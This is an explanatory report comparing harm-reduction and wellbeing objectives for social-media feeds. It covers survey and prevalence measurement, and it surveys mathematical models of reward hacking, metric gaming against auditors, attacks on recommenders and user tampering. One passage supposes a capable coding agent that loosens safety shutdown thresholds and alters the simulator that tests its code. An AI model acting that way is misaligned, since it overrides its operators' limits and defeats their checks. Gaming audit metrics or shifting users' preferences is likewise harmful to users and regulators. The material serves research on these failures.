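Even a perfect labeller can count only violations of a written policy. A stream of flattering holiday photos may make a 14-year-old miserable without breaking any rule. In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey of the field from inside the company, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that prevalence ignores who the viewer is and, unless someone adds a severity score, how severe the violation is. If the dieting video from the earlier example broke a rule, the view that caused a relapse would count as much as each of the thousand that did nothing. Halevy and colleagues also considered some grave harms, such as those to children's safety, too rare to measure this way.

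Prevalence also misses some content that breaks the rules. Meta's figures exclude private conversations. Much bullying is also recognisable only to the people involved. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021) reports that the company's first bullying figures, published that year, covered only cases it could recognise without further information such as a report from the victim.

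The alternative is to ask users, as Instagram did on a large scale in summer 2021. Its internal report, Meta (2024), later became public as a court exhibit. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group CCDH, puts the number of respondents at almost 240,000. Instagram asked each person whether each of five problems, drawn at random from a list of 22, had happened in the last seven days, longer ago or never. Anyone who reported recent problems then answered questions about one of them, including where in the app it happened, how often, and how long the feeling lasted.

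In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. That is not a rate of harm, since the problems included app crashes and too many advertisements. The answers about each problem are more useful. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports from court disclosures that among users aged 13 to 15, 21% had seen posts that made them feel worse about themselves, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance, 11% had been bullied and 8% had seen content about self-harm. Girls of that age were almost twice as likely as boys to feel worse about themselves, and boys were more likely to report being bullied. Of all respondents who had recently received an unwanted advance, 68.6% said it came through direct messages, which prevalence sampling doesn't cover.

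Lubin and colleagues compare the 11% who reported bullying with a published prevalence of 0.08% and conclude that prevalence does not match the scale of what people experience. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 0.08% is Facebook's figure, according to Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022), while the 11% comes from Instagram, where prevalence was 0.05% to 0.06% in the third quarter of 2021. A bigger problem is that prevalence is a share of views, while the 11% is a share of people. If 0.05% of views showed bullying and these views were spread evenly, someone who saw 233 posts in a week would have an 11% chance of seeing at least one bullying post, so both figures could be accurate. They also measure different things, since most people who see a bullying post are not its target.

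The same caution applies to testimony by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, in a trial that 29 US states brought against the company. UNN's *Whistleblower claimed that teenagers encountered harmful content hundreds of times more often* (2026), citing the BBC, reports his testimony that Meta's reports put graphic or violent content at 0.01% to 0.02%, while internal surveys gave a figure 100 to 400 times higher. Meta denies the states' allegations. Much of this ratio could come from counting people instead of views. But the ratio doesn't affect his underlying complaint that prevalence is a very narrow measure and that harm is whatever people experience as harm.

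Surveys also have faults. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition, according to The Straits Times' *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram report seeing unwanted nude* (2026). People misremember which week something happened and disagree about what counts as an insult. Lubin and colleagues accept that survey answers are harder to calibrate than prevalence and probably change less when the product changes. But when Instagram also surveyed a holdout group, users from whom it had withheld recent changes, it found that people with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violent images and more likely to have concerns about privacy. Outsiders can also run these surveys, whereas they can't measure prevalence because they have no access to a random sample of views.

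A ranking system could not learn much directly from Instagram's survey, because users who reported feeling worse about themselves at some point in the past week did not say which of several hundred posts was responsible.

### Scales for mood, life satisfaction and symptoms

Wellbeing has no agreed definition, as Stray and colleagues note, so choosing a questionnaire means choosing a definition. The main questionnaires differ most in the period they cover.

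| Measure | What it captures | Period | Could a ranker learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood report | How calm, happy or tense someone feels | Right now | Yes, for short-lived effects |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | An overall judgement of one's life | No set period | Barely; it suits comparisons of groups |
| PERMA Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment | Life in general | Barely, for the same reason |
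| PHQ-8 | Eight symptoms of depression | Last two weeks | Poorly, and the answers are health data |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety | Last two weeks | Poorly, and the answers are health data |
| Item-level survey | An opinion of one post or video | The last few moments | Yes, readily |

Researchers collect momentary reports by having a phone prompt people, typically several times a day, to say how they feel. The answers depend very little on memory, and researchers can match each one to what the person saw in the previous hour. But a system trained on such reports would bury the friend's news of illness, as the calm score did. It would also have to keep interrupting people, which makes them less calm.

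The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements, such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, giving a total between 5 and 35. Someone upset by a friend's illness may still give the same answers as last month, so the scale handles temporary distress better than a measure of current mood does. It is less suited to ranking because health, money and marriage affect the total far more than a feed does. The PERMA Profiler has 23 questions covering Seligman's five elements of wellbeing and a few extras, such as loneliness. Researchers can use the separate scores to check whether a feed has raised positive emotion while weakening relationships, which a single total could hide.

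PHQ-8 and GAD-7 are medical questionnaires about symptoms of depression and anxiety. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for maximum totals of 24 and 21. A score of 10 or more is the usual sign that someone may need a proper assessment. PHQ-8 omits its parent scale's question about thoughts of death or self-harm, partly because a researcher running a large survey may be unable to help a person who answers yes. Many people without depression or anxiety score close to zero, and their scores can't fall much further however pleasant their feeds become. The scales therefore fit harm reduction at least as well as positive-state optimisation. Unlike prevalence, they measure an injury that harmful exposure might cause.

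Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise chatbots for long-term wellbeing, and they face the same measurement problem. For evaluating a system in a study, they recommend the life-satisfaction and PERMA scales, with follow-ups days or weeks later with participants who consent. For training, one of their suggestions is a second model that predicts the eventual outcome from the early part of a conversation. For a feed, such a model would predict next month's life satisfaction from this week's posts. That would give a ranker something to learn from every day, but the prediction would be another proxy, and someone would still need to collect next month's answers to check it. Anderson and colleagues take seriously the objection that such answers are noisy, sparse and a risk to privacy. They reply that engagement, the current target, also shapes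 long-run outcomes, and that nobody audits it.

### Asking about one post at a time

Item-level surveys avoid most of the delay. A platform shows a video and immediately asks whether it was worth the viewer's time. Few people answer, so the platform trains a model on their answers to predict what every other user would say about every other video. Stray and colleagues describe this as common in industry and a promising way to bring values into ranking, provided the platform keeps comparing predictions with new answers.

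*Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, is the most detailed published validation of such a question. It tested a question about how likely viewers were to come back to the platform for similar posts, and compared it with two others, about whether the video was worth the viewer's time and how far it matched their interests. The researchers first interviewed eight people for half an hour each about what they took the question to mean. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected about 64,000 answers to the new question, 76,000 to the one about time and 59,000 to the one about interests, from users in 18 countries. The survey appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped, so the answers didn't come only from people who had liked what they saw.

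Answers to the new question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest. Bakhshi and colleagues take this to mean that the questions overlap but are not duplicates. These correlations are between averages for each type of content, which usually correlate more strongly than individual answers do. Likes, comments and other recorded behaviour were poor predictors of a person's answer, so the question added new information.

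The main test was whether an answer helped predict if the user would return the next day. A model based on the user's recent activity was right 78% of the time, and adding the answer raised this to 83%. The probability that the model scored a user who returned above one who did not rose from 0.830 to 0.860 overall, and from 0.63 to 0.70 for people with little history on the platform. Neither of the other two questions improved the predictions significantly, and "worth your time" added nothing.

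This is good evidence that the question measures intention to return, but hardly evidence about wellbeing. A question that asks people to predict their own behaviour should predict it better than one that asks for their opinion. The failure of "worth your time" counts against it only if return is the goal. A video that teaches someone to fix a tap may be well worth their time but give them no reason to open the app the next day. Someone who regrets every evening spent on gambling clips can accurately say that they will return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day return and a 14-day live test of the resulting ranking don't establish longer-run value to users.

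Asking users whether a video was "worth your time" comes closer to what critics of engagement want, because it requires a judgement. But users judge only one video, seconds after watching it. An evening spent on forty videos may not be worthwhile even if each video was worth a minute, and no item-level survey would detect that.

### Reading emotion from faces, voices and text

Software that recognised feelings would spare users from answering questions about them. But tools such as Hume AI's measure expressions, and psychologists disagree about how much expressions reveal. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. It also found that expressions of the same emotion vary widely between cultures and situations, and even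 in the same person from one occasion to the next. People may also scowl when they are concentrating.

The strongest evidence for common patterns in facial expression comes from Cowen and colleagues, who in 2021 analysed six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. But these are averages over very large numbers of people, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. Expressions can carry some information about emotion in general and still be a poor basis for deciding that a particular user is sad at a particular moment.

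Feeds make the task harder because people often scroll alone with a blank face and say nothing for a voice model to analyse. Text is plentiful, and Halevy and colleagues describe models that rate how positive it is and how worked up its writer sounds. But these models rate the emotion the writer expresses, and an angry post can comfort a reader who agrees with it. Even the writer's feelings are hard to infer from word counts. Kross and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of emotional words in people's Facebook posts did not track how they said they felt, although human readers of the same posts did somewhat better.

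Researchers normally validate an emotion detector by comparing its output with what people say they felt. A platform can then use the detector instead of asking every user, but the results will reflect errors in those self-reports as well as the detector's own errors.

### Finding small effects

Researchers express effects on wellbeing in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's scores ordinarily differ. An effect of 0.1 SD is small and 0.5 is moderate. If scores on the life-satisfaction scale have an SD of 7 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is about a third of a point on a scale that runs from 5 to 35. To look for it, researchers can give two random groups different feeds and compare their average scores. The number of people needed in each group is

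n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in SDs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For d = 0.05 the answer is about 6,300 people per group. For d = 0.15 it is about 700, because an effect three times as large needs only a ninth as many people. Surveying everyone beforehand helps too. If the earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, the 6,300 falls to about 3,200.

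Groups of this size would strain a university's budget, but a company with a billion users could easily recruit them. Ranking posts by their effect on wellbeing would mean estimating the effect of each one, and the formula gives much larger groups for that. If a single post changed life satisfaction by 0.001 SD, which seems generous, comparing people who saw it with people who didn't would take nearly 16 million people in each group. A company can therefore use the long-term scales to evaluate a whole feed, but not to rank the posts in it.

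Surveying more people doesn't correct the bias caused by non-response. If 20 of 100 users rate their calm at 3 out of 10 and the other 80 rate it at 7, the average is 6.2. If a new feed annoys half of the less calm users so much that they leave before the survey, the average rises to 6.56, although nobody has become calmer. This apparent gain of 0.22 SD is larger than either of the effects in the calculation above. Non-response of this order is realistic. In Instagram's survey of bad experiences, 67.5% of respondents reached the end, and that figure excludes anyone who ignored the invitation. Bakhshi and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from groups that seldom answered, defined by age, region, length of membership and activity. Weighting can't correct for differences the platform hasn't recorded, and mood is usually one of them.

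A passing mood might also affect how people answer questions about their life as a whole. A 1983 study found that people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but an analysis of over a million Americans 30 years later found no reliable effect of weather. In a randomised experiment, ordinary moods should average out between the groups. A survey that appears inside the feed is more of a problem, because the feed has just influenced the person's mood. A soothing video immediately before the question could raise reported life satisfaction even if the person's life is no better. Asking by email on another day mostly removes this problem, but fewer people reply. Stray and colleagues list further distortions, including the wording of questions and people's wish to give answers that others would approve of.

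Slow effects are the hardest to deal with. The PHQ-8 covers the previous two weeks, so a survey one week into an experiment partly measures the week before it began. People also get used to changes, so a feed that raises mood in its first week may have no effect by its tenth. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that short-term gains in wellbeing may not last. Harm can also build up too slowly to show up in an experiment of a few weeks.

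### Which side is better measured

Exposure to rule-breaking content is much better measured than wellbeing. A platform can estimate it every day without surveying users, state the margin of error and correct for known mistakes. These estimates are far more useful than any wellbeing measure for enforcing a limit on harmful exposure or noticing that a ranking change has made things worse. Their main weakness is that the platform writes the rules and can lower the measured prevalence by narrowing them. Surveys of bad experiences are the best available check on this, especially when outsiders run them.

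Harm reduction loses its measurement advantage when the question is whether people are better off. Prevalence measures views of harmful content, so a platform that has halved it still doesn't know whether anyone is less depressed. To find out, it would need to randomly assign users to two groups and compare them over several months, using a depression questionnaire such as the PHQ-8. It would need the same kind of experiment to show that a feed makes people more satisfied with their lives.

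Ranking posts under either objective depends on predictions about individual posts. Expert reviewers can check a harm classifier's prediction that a post breaks a rule, but only the viewer can check a prediction about whether a post was "worth your time". Platforms can use both kinds of prediction now, but no one has shown that a high "worth your time" score today leads to a higher score on a wellbeing scale months later. Until someone does, a company that ranks by "worth your time" answers can fairly claim to show people more of what they value, but not to improve their wellbeing.

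## Mathematical models of how each objective can be gamed

Mathematical models show how reward hacking and gaming arise under assumptions that real feeds only partly meet. In these models, harm reduction and positive-state optimisation are each vulnerable to both problems, though in different ways.

### What the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine a score that covers only J of them (J < L). The designer always prefers more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, such as a user's attention, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum. The machine optimises only this score, raising it step by step.

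They proved that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. If an unscored attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the score by taking a little away from that attribute and spending the freed resources on a scored one, so the process would not have settled.

In this example with invented numbers, a user's welfare is the sum of two scores, calm and informed. Because attention is limited, calm² + informed² can't exceed 100, and neither score can fall below zero. The user starts with calm at 3 and informed at 8, and the platform ranks by calm alone.

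| Stage | Calm (the score) | Being informed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| No spare attention left | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Best point | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Further optimisation | 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Calm rises at every stage, so a company that looks only at calm will think the project is going well. The user gains the first three points of calm without becoming less informed. With the last point, the user's score for being informed falls by 4.36 points, leaving them worse off than at the start.

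Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Whichever two they put in the score, welfare rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level. This happened even when wellbeing was one of the two, so adding a wellbeing term to the score doesn't remove the problem.

The size of the loss depends on how low the unscored attributes can fall. The paper notes that an attribute at its minimum may be no great loss, but it also proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns tend to ensure, and at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, being informed cannot fall below zero, and the user loses one point overall.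 If the bottom of the scale were a user who doesn't know that a wildfire is approaching, no amount of calm would make up for it.

A list of harms is also an incomplete score. Suppose a platform maximises engagement minus a penalty for bullying and self-harm, but not for gambling. The penalty removes a bullying post from the feed, and the most engaging remaining post replaces it. If that is a betting clip with an engagement score of 0.25, and the next best is a landscape clip with 0.15, users see more gambling because the platform reduced bullying. The engagement term causes this. A system that only minimised bullying and self-harm would rank the two clips equally.

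One remedy is to hold everything outside the score constant. If being informed is fixed at 8, the system can raise calm only to 6, and welfare reaches 14, very near the best possible. But the designer must find and protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

The other remedy is to change the score often. At each review, the designer works out which attributes would currently add the most welfare for the resources they use, and scores those until the next review. In the example, the designer ranks by calm while it is lower than being informed, and switches when calm overtakes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such reviews improve welfare if they are frequent enough and the system doesn't waste resources. But the reviewer has to know how informed users are, which the platform had not been measuring. A company that adjusts its ranking every week but surveys wellbeing once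 a year is probably reviewing too slowly.

### Very capable systems

In the calm example, the damage comes only after the system has optimised for a long time. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what happens when an extremely capable agent optimises a fixed score that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent produced them. A feed that maximises users' life satisfaction after three months has this kind of objective, but a filter that bars gore does not, because it restricts what the system shows regardless of what happens afterwards.

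They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or its designer's wishes achieves little and breaks little. Their example is a robot with an untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there. An agent that knows the world very well but pursues an arbitrary goal is far more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of these two agents.

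More competent agents are therefore more dangerous. An untrained coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one with the goal of reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. There would be fewer outages, but the risk of a huge blackout would grow.

The main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes the score must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

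information in bits ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Suppose that perfect performance is 1, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 (with an allowance for how much that varies), and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the score needs at least 2.3 million bits, a manageable amount roughly the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because they think acceptable outcomes are far rarer than this example assumes. Describing one acceptable outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them, since most would turn out to be unattainable.

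The theorem also has strong conditions: the designer fixes the score in advance, which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to which are good, and learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The paper relaxes the last condition by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argues that the requirement could stay just as large.

They then proved that limiting the agent's capability can help. Provided some uninformed behaviours turn out better than others, then however little information a score may contain, there is some score that beats uninformed behaviour when optimised to some gentle level. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In practice, developers limit optimisation by penalising a system for departing from an earlier version of itself, or by stopping its training early. In the calm example, too, stopping at the third row of the table is better than stopping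 at the start or the end. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but doesn't give a method for finding it.

Little of the catastrophe result carries over to a system that only ranks existing posts. If X's ranker pursued an arbitrary goal, it would choose 35 arbitrary posts from a few thousand, and the feed would be dull and about as good as a random one. The theorem depends on a gap between acting at random and pursuing an arbitrary goal, and here there would be hardly any, so it does not apply to feeds. Companies also keep revising their objectives. Marklund and colleagues leave systems with frozen parameters to future work.

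The gradual loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a more realistic worry for a feed than the catastrophe result, because it requires only competing attributes and persistent optimisation. The catastrophe result would matter more for recommenders that can act in more ways, such as by writing posts, planning over months or changing what users want.

### Rewarding a means as an end

People often value calm or confidence for what it lets them do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a small reward for a means to an end produces the worst possible result. The example adapts easily to a feed.

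Someone watches interview-coaching videos to gain the confidence to apply for jobs. An ordinary evening is worth 0 to her, an evening of coaching is worth −1 because it is tedious, and an evening on which she applies for a job is worth 20. After each application, about 100 ordinary evenings pass before another suitable job appears. If she watches one evening of coaching and then applies, she gains 19 points every 102 evenings, or about 0.19 an evening.

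Now suppose the platform gives each evening of coaching a score of +1, because her confidence is rising, and scores everything else correctly. Coaching followed by an application scores 21 points every 102 evenings, or 0.21 an evening, while endless coaching scores 1 an evening. The system therefore keeps her on coaching videos, and she loses a point every evening, the lowest average possible in the example.

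The proof covers only this kind of example, but Marklund and colleagues expect problems wherever the valuable event is rare and the unpleasant preparation for it is easy to repeat. They also proved that a common method of learning objectives from people's choices can introduce the error. The job-seeker chooses coaching over comedy to get the job, but the method may infer that she likes coaching.

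A platform that aims to reduce harm can make a similar mistake if it treats fewer views of dieting videos as an end in itself and removes helpful accounts of recovery along with the videos.

### Showing the version that scores low

A platform can also lower its measured harm while showing people equally harmful posts. The same hateful message can appear with a different caption, thumbnail, translation or wording, and an automatic detector may score the versions very differently. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied a platform that knows how an auditor will score it and chooses versions accordingly. The auditor averages the detector's scores over all views and passes the platform if the average is at or below a set limit, which is 0.20 in most of their examples.

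In their main example, one harmful post scores 0.85 in its original version and 0.10 in a manipulated one. A feed made up entirely of the manipulated version also scores 0.10, so it passes with half the budget unused, although every view is harmful. They proved that a platform can shift any metric that scores versions directly, as this one does, whenever two versions with the same meaning receive different scores.

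They fix this by grouping versions with the same meaning into a class and giving every version the highest score in its class. They call this the semantic envelope. The manipulated post now scores 0.85, like the original, so the platform gains nothing by swapping versions. Using the class average would also remove the incentive to swap, but it would lower every version's score to 0.475, including that of the original, which the detector had already identified as dangerous. They proved that the envelope raises scores no more than necessary if all versions in a class must score the same and no version may score less than before.

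The envelope also supports a certificate, meaning an upper limit on harmful exposure that holds whatever the platform chooses to show. To calculate it, the auditor finds the highest score in each harmful class and takes the lowest of these figures, which the authors call coverage. With coverage of 0.85, every harmful view contributes at least 0.85 to the total before averaging. If a share H of views is harmful, the average score is therefore at least 0.85 × H. Turning this round gives

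harmful exposure ≤ measured score ÷ coverage = 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 0.235

so at most 23.5% of views can be harmful. Under direct scoring, the platform can use the version that scores 0.10, and the same calculation gives 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2. A limit of 200% of views is useless. The envelope fails in the same way if the detector misses every version of some harmful post. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to report any such class separately as uncertified.

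Auditors can also mislabel posts, so the certificate needs an extra term for the share of views that might carry a wrong label. With coverage of 0.90 and a possible error of 0.18 on each version, the limit rises from 0.222 to 0.402. An average error rate isn't enough, because the platform could direct most of its views to the few mislabelled versions.

A simulation tested how large the loophole could be by letting a platform choose its most profitable feed within the budget of 0.20. The results with the ten invented versions were as follows.

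| How the auditor scores versions | Views that were harmful | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | 100% | 0.820 |
| Average of the class | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| Highest in the class | 7.4% | 0.672 |

The 7.4% is below the certified limit because harmless posts use up part of the budget. The most profitable harmless post scored 0.14, and the platform mixed in a harmful one scoring 0.95 until the average reached 0.20. Across 500 random catalogues of posts, average harmful exposure was 100% under separate scoring and 11.6% under the envelope. In another test, which gave invented scores to classes of sentences from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, harmful exposure was 47.2% under separate scoring and 17.2% under the envelope.

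All these scores and profits are invented. In the catalogues, the manipulated versions were slightly more profitable than the originals, so the platform had an incentive to use them. The results show that the loophole can be very large, but not that any platform uses it.

The certificate's limit of 23.5% is also much looser than the figures platforms already publish, so it doesn't help a regulator when a platform reports that 0.05% of views go to bullying. To certify harmful exposure below 0.1% with coverage of 0.85, the auditor would need a budget of 0.00085. Every harmless post in the example scores at least 0.05, so no feed could pass. The method could certify harm that rare only if the detector gave harmless posts scores very close to zero.

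The model covers only the choice among known versions under fixed rules. It leaves out platforms that invent new versions, lobby over the auditor's rules or dispute what counts as harmful. It also leaves out sampling error, gaming by users and harm that moves to another platform. Grouping versions is difficult too, because a chain of small rewordings can end in a post with a different meaning. Rewording has less effect on prevalence estimates based on human review, since a reviewer can recognise a reworded insult.

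### The hacks compared

Each objective also has simpler hacks, which need no knowledge of a detector.

| Objective | Hack | Effect on the score | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction | Show nothing | Harmful exposure falls to zero | They lose whatever the feed gave them |
| Harm reduction | Add harmless filler | The harmful share falls | They see as much harm as before and spend longer |
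| Harm reduction | Narrow the definition of harm | Harmful exposure falls | They see the same posts |
| Harm reduction | Lose distressed users | Harmful exposure falls | The people most at risk leave |
| Positive state | Favour users who are easily pleased | The average rises | Others gain less or get worse |
| Positive state | Time the survey well | The average rises | Nothing changes |
| Positive state | Numb people | Calm rises | They feel less, including when they have reason to feel more |

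A platform's harm score can improve considerably when distressed users leave. Suppose 1,000 people each see 200 posts a week. A hundred of them are distressed and see 20 harmful posts each, while the other 900 see one each. Harmful exposure is 2,900 views out of 200,000, or 1.45%. If half the distressed users leave, it falls to 1,900 out of 190,000, or 1%. The score has improved by almost a third, although nobody who stayed has a better feed. The people who left may be better off without the platform, or may have gone somewhere worse, but the platform can't tell which from its own figures.

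Average calm can also rise while some users become less calm. If a new ranking raises calm by 0.3 points for 800 cheerful users and lowers it by 0.5 for 200 anxious ones, the average rises by 0.14. A company that looks only at the average will launch the change. It could prevent this by requiring that no large group become less calm.

Outsiders with access to the right records could catch most of these hacks. They could count harmful views as well as measure their share, which would expose a platform that lowers the share by adding filler. They could apply last year's definition of harm to this year's posts to see whether the definition has narrowed. They could also survey people who have left to learn whether distress drove them away, and survey users at random times so that the platform can't choose to ask just after a soothing clip.

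Numbing is the hardest form of gaming to detect. A numbed user may sincerely report feeling calm, so surveys will not reveal the problem. A platform could check whether users still feel a normal range of emotions, which the Hume Initiative, in its guidelines, already asks developers to preserve. Harm reduction has an advantage here, because reviewers can re-examine a post that the platform has relabelled as harmless but not how a user felt months ago.

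### Gaming by creators and users

Creators and users have their own reasons to push a score up or down. On the game store Steam, players have organised large numbers of bad reviews to protest against a publisher's decisions. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) describes how a few carefully designed fake ratings can have surprisingly large effects, and cites a study in which a single malicious bot shifted collective outcomes through a recommender.

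Some of this activity is fairly benign. ELLIS's *Applications of algorithmic collective action* reports that, in tests on a music recommender, groups controlling under 0.01% of the training data won a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data, while other songs lost little. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses campaigns in which users try to boost posts they believe an algorithm is suppressing by deliberately interacting with them. Such a campaign could rescue a wrongly demoted post about illness or, equally, a rightly demoted post that encourages self-harm.

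Publishing a score helps both auditors and attackers. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a paper on coordinated manipulation of X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, Community Notes, points out that attackers can study the system's scoring code and, after 48 hours, its complete data. Attackers on most large recommenders have much less information.

Harm reduction is especially exposed when it relies on users' reports, because reports are rare and a small group can easily outnumber the honest ones. The clearest evidence concerns risk-controlling recommenders, which put a firm limit on unwanted posts. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, designed one that works as follows:

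1. A model gives each candidate post a score, which can be its estimate of how unlikely the user is to reject the post with a button such as "Not interested".
2. The system removes posts that score below a threshold.
3. It chooses the threshold from the records of past users, so that the average share of rejected posts stays within a limit, c.
4. It fills the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and did not reject.

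For step 3, the system uses the loosest threshold that satisfies

(Q × average share rejected + 1) ÷ (Q + 1) ≤ c

where Q is the number of past users. The added 1 allows for one more user who rejects everything. If future users resemble past ones, the average share of unwanted posts will stay within c, however poor the model in step 1 is. A poor model only means that the system has to remove more posts.

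Step 4 includes repeats because removal alone may leave nothing to show. Suppose there are four candidate videos, and the user would reject the one with the highest score. If at most 10% of the videos shown can be unwanted, showing all four breaks the limit, because 25% are unwanted. Raising the threshold removes the other three first, which increases that percentage, so the system can meet the limit only with an empty feed.

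*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou to test how attackers could exploit this design. Attackers reject posts that most people like, which raises the average in step 3 and makes the system tighten the threshold for everybody. The earlier study found that even among Kuaishou users who had rejected at least one video, over 95% rejected fewer than one in a hundred. If 1% of past users rejected everything, a limit of 2% would work like a limit of about 1% for everyone else.

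Forty attackers, about 1% of users, lowered a standard measure of ranking quality for other users by up to 20% while rejecting at most 1% of the videos they saw. When they rejected 10%, up to 80% of the videos recommended to others were repeats. These figures assume that the attackers know the platform's hidden risk scores. When 0.2% of users attacked and rejected 10% of videos, simply targeting popular videos lowered ranking quality by about 2%, compared with 10% for attackers who knew the scores.

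The attackers also couldn't target a particular category of video. Rejecting every video in one category reduced its exposure no more than rejecting the same number at random, because the threshold doesn't depend on category. De Toni and colleagues found that setting each user's threshold from their own feedback reduced the damage. The 2025 study had suggested the same change for another reason, since even without an attack the heaviest reporters appeared to set the threshold for everyone. However, a personal threshold needs enough feedback from each person, and most people give very little.

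A system trained on survey answers about calm could face similar attacks, since few people answer surveys and a coordinated group could lie. A simple defence is for the platform to choose at random whom it asks, because attackers can't make a survey appear the way they can press a "Not interested" button whenever they like. Random sampling protects prevalence estimates in the same way.

### The floor of zero

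A defender of harm reduction might argue that it is safer because harmful exposure can't fall below zero. Once a platform has removed every harmful post, it has nothing more to gain, whereas a platform that optimises for calm can always try to make people a little calmer.

This is partly right. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the unscored attributes keep falling because the machine can always raise its score by taking resources from them. A system that only minimises harm can't raise its score any further once harm reaches zero. But a calm score on a ten-point scale also has a limit, at 10. Real platforms are unlikely to reach either limit, and getting close to zero harm can mean removing a lot of harmless content. In the earlier prevalence example, nearly three-quarters of the views the labeller flagged were harmless, so a platform that removed everything flagged would lose more harmless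 content than harmful.

The penalty and limit formulas also remove the floor, because both still maximise engagement, which has no natural stopping point. When the listed harms reach zero, the system keeps searching for engaging content, including content with harms that nobody listed, such as the betting clips.

A bigger problem is that a recommender may eliminate harmful exposure and still serve users badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if a designer wants a guarantee against the worst a machine could do with an incomplete score, the best choice is to switch the machine off immediately, for a gain of zero. They call this result unsatisfying. Applied to a feed, it means having no recommender.

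The attacks on risk-controlling recommenders directly test the argument. De Toni and colleagues proved that attackers can only make the guarantee against unwanted posts stricter. The attacks therefore improved the feed as measured by harm, even when four-fifths of it consisted of repeats.

Harm reduction tends to fail more visibly. People notice an empty or repetitive feed and can complain or leave, whereas a numbed user may have no complaint. This strengthens the case for a firm limit on severe harms, where losing some harmless posts is acceptable.

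The useful part of the floor argument is that the system stops, and a platform can build a stopping point into a positive objective too. In the calm example, a system that stops when calm reaches 7 leaves the score for being informed at about 7.1 and welfare at 14.1, which is almost the maximum. Stopping at 9.5 leaves welfare at 12.6. Zero is an obvious target for harm, even if people disagree about what to count, but calm has no obvious target. A platform that doesn't measure how informed its users are can't tell whether stopping at 7 or 9.5 is better for them.

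## Simulations and cases of systems that change their users

A recommender can raise its score by finding posts that suit a person better, or by changing what the person wants so that the posts it already has suit them. A change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed them is called a preference shift, and it can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Most research on preference shifts uses simulated users, but chat assistants have provided a prominent real case of a system that learned to please people in ways that were bad for them.

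### Why changing the user can pay

A system that ranks only for the next click, which researchers call myopic, is not rewarded for changing what the user will want next week, though it may do so by accident. A system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise a month of clicks is rewarded for anything that raises later clicks, including a change in the user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) named this user tampering and proposed a test for it. A recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a setting where recommendations had no effect on what people want.

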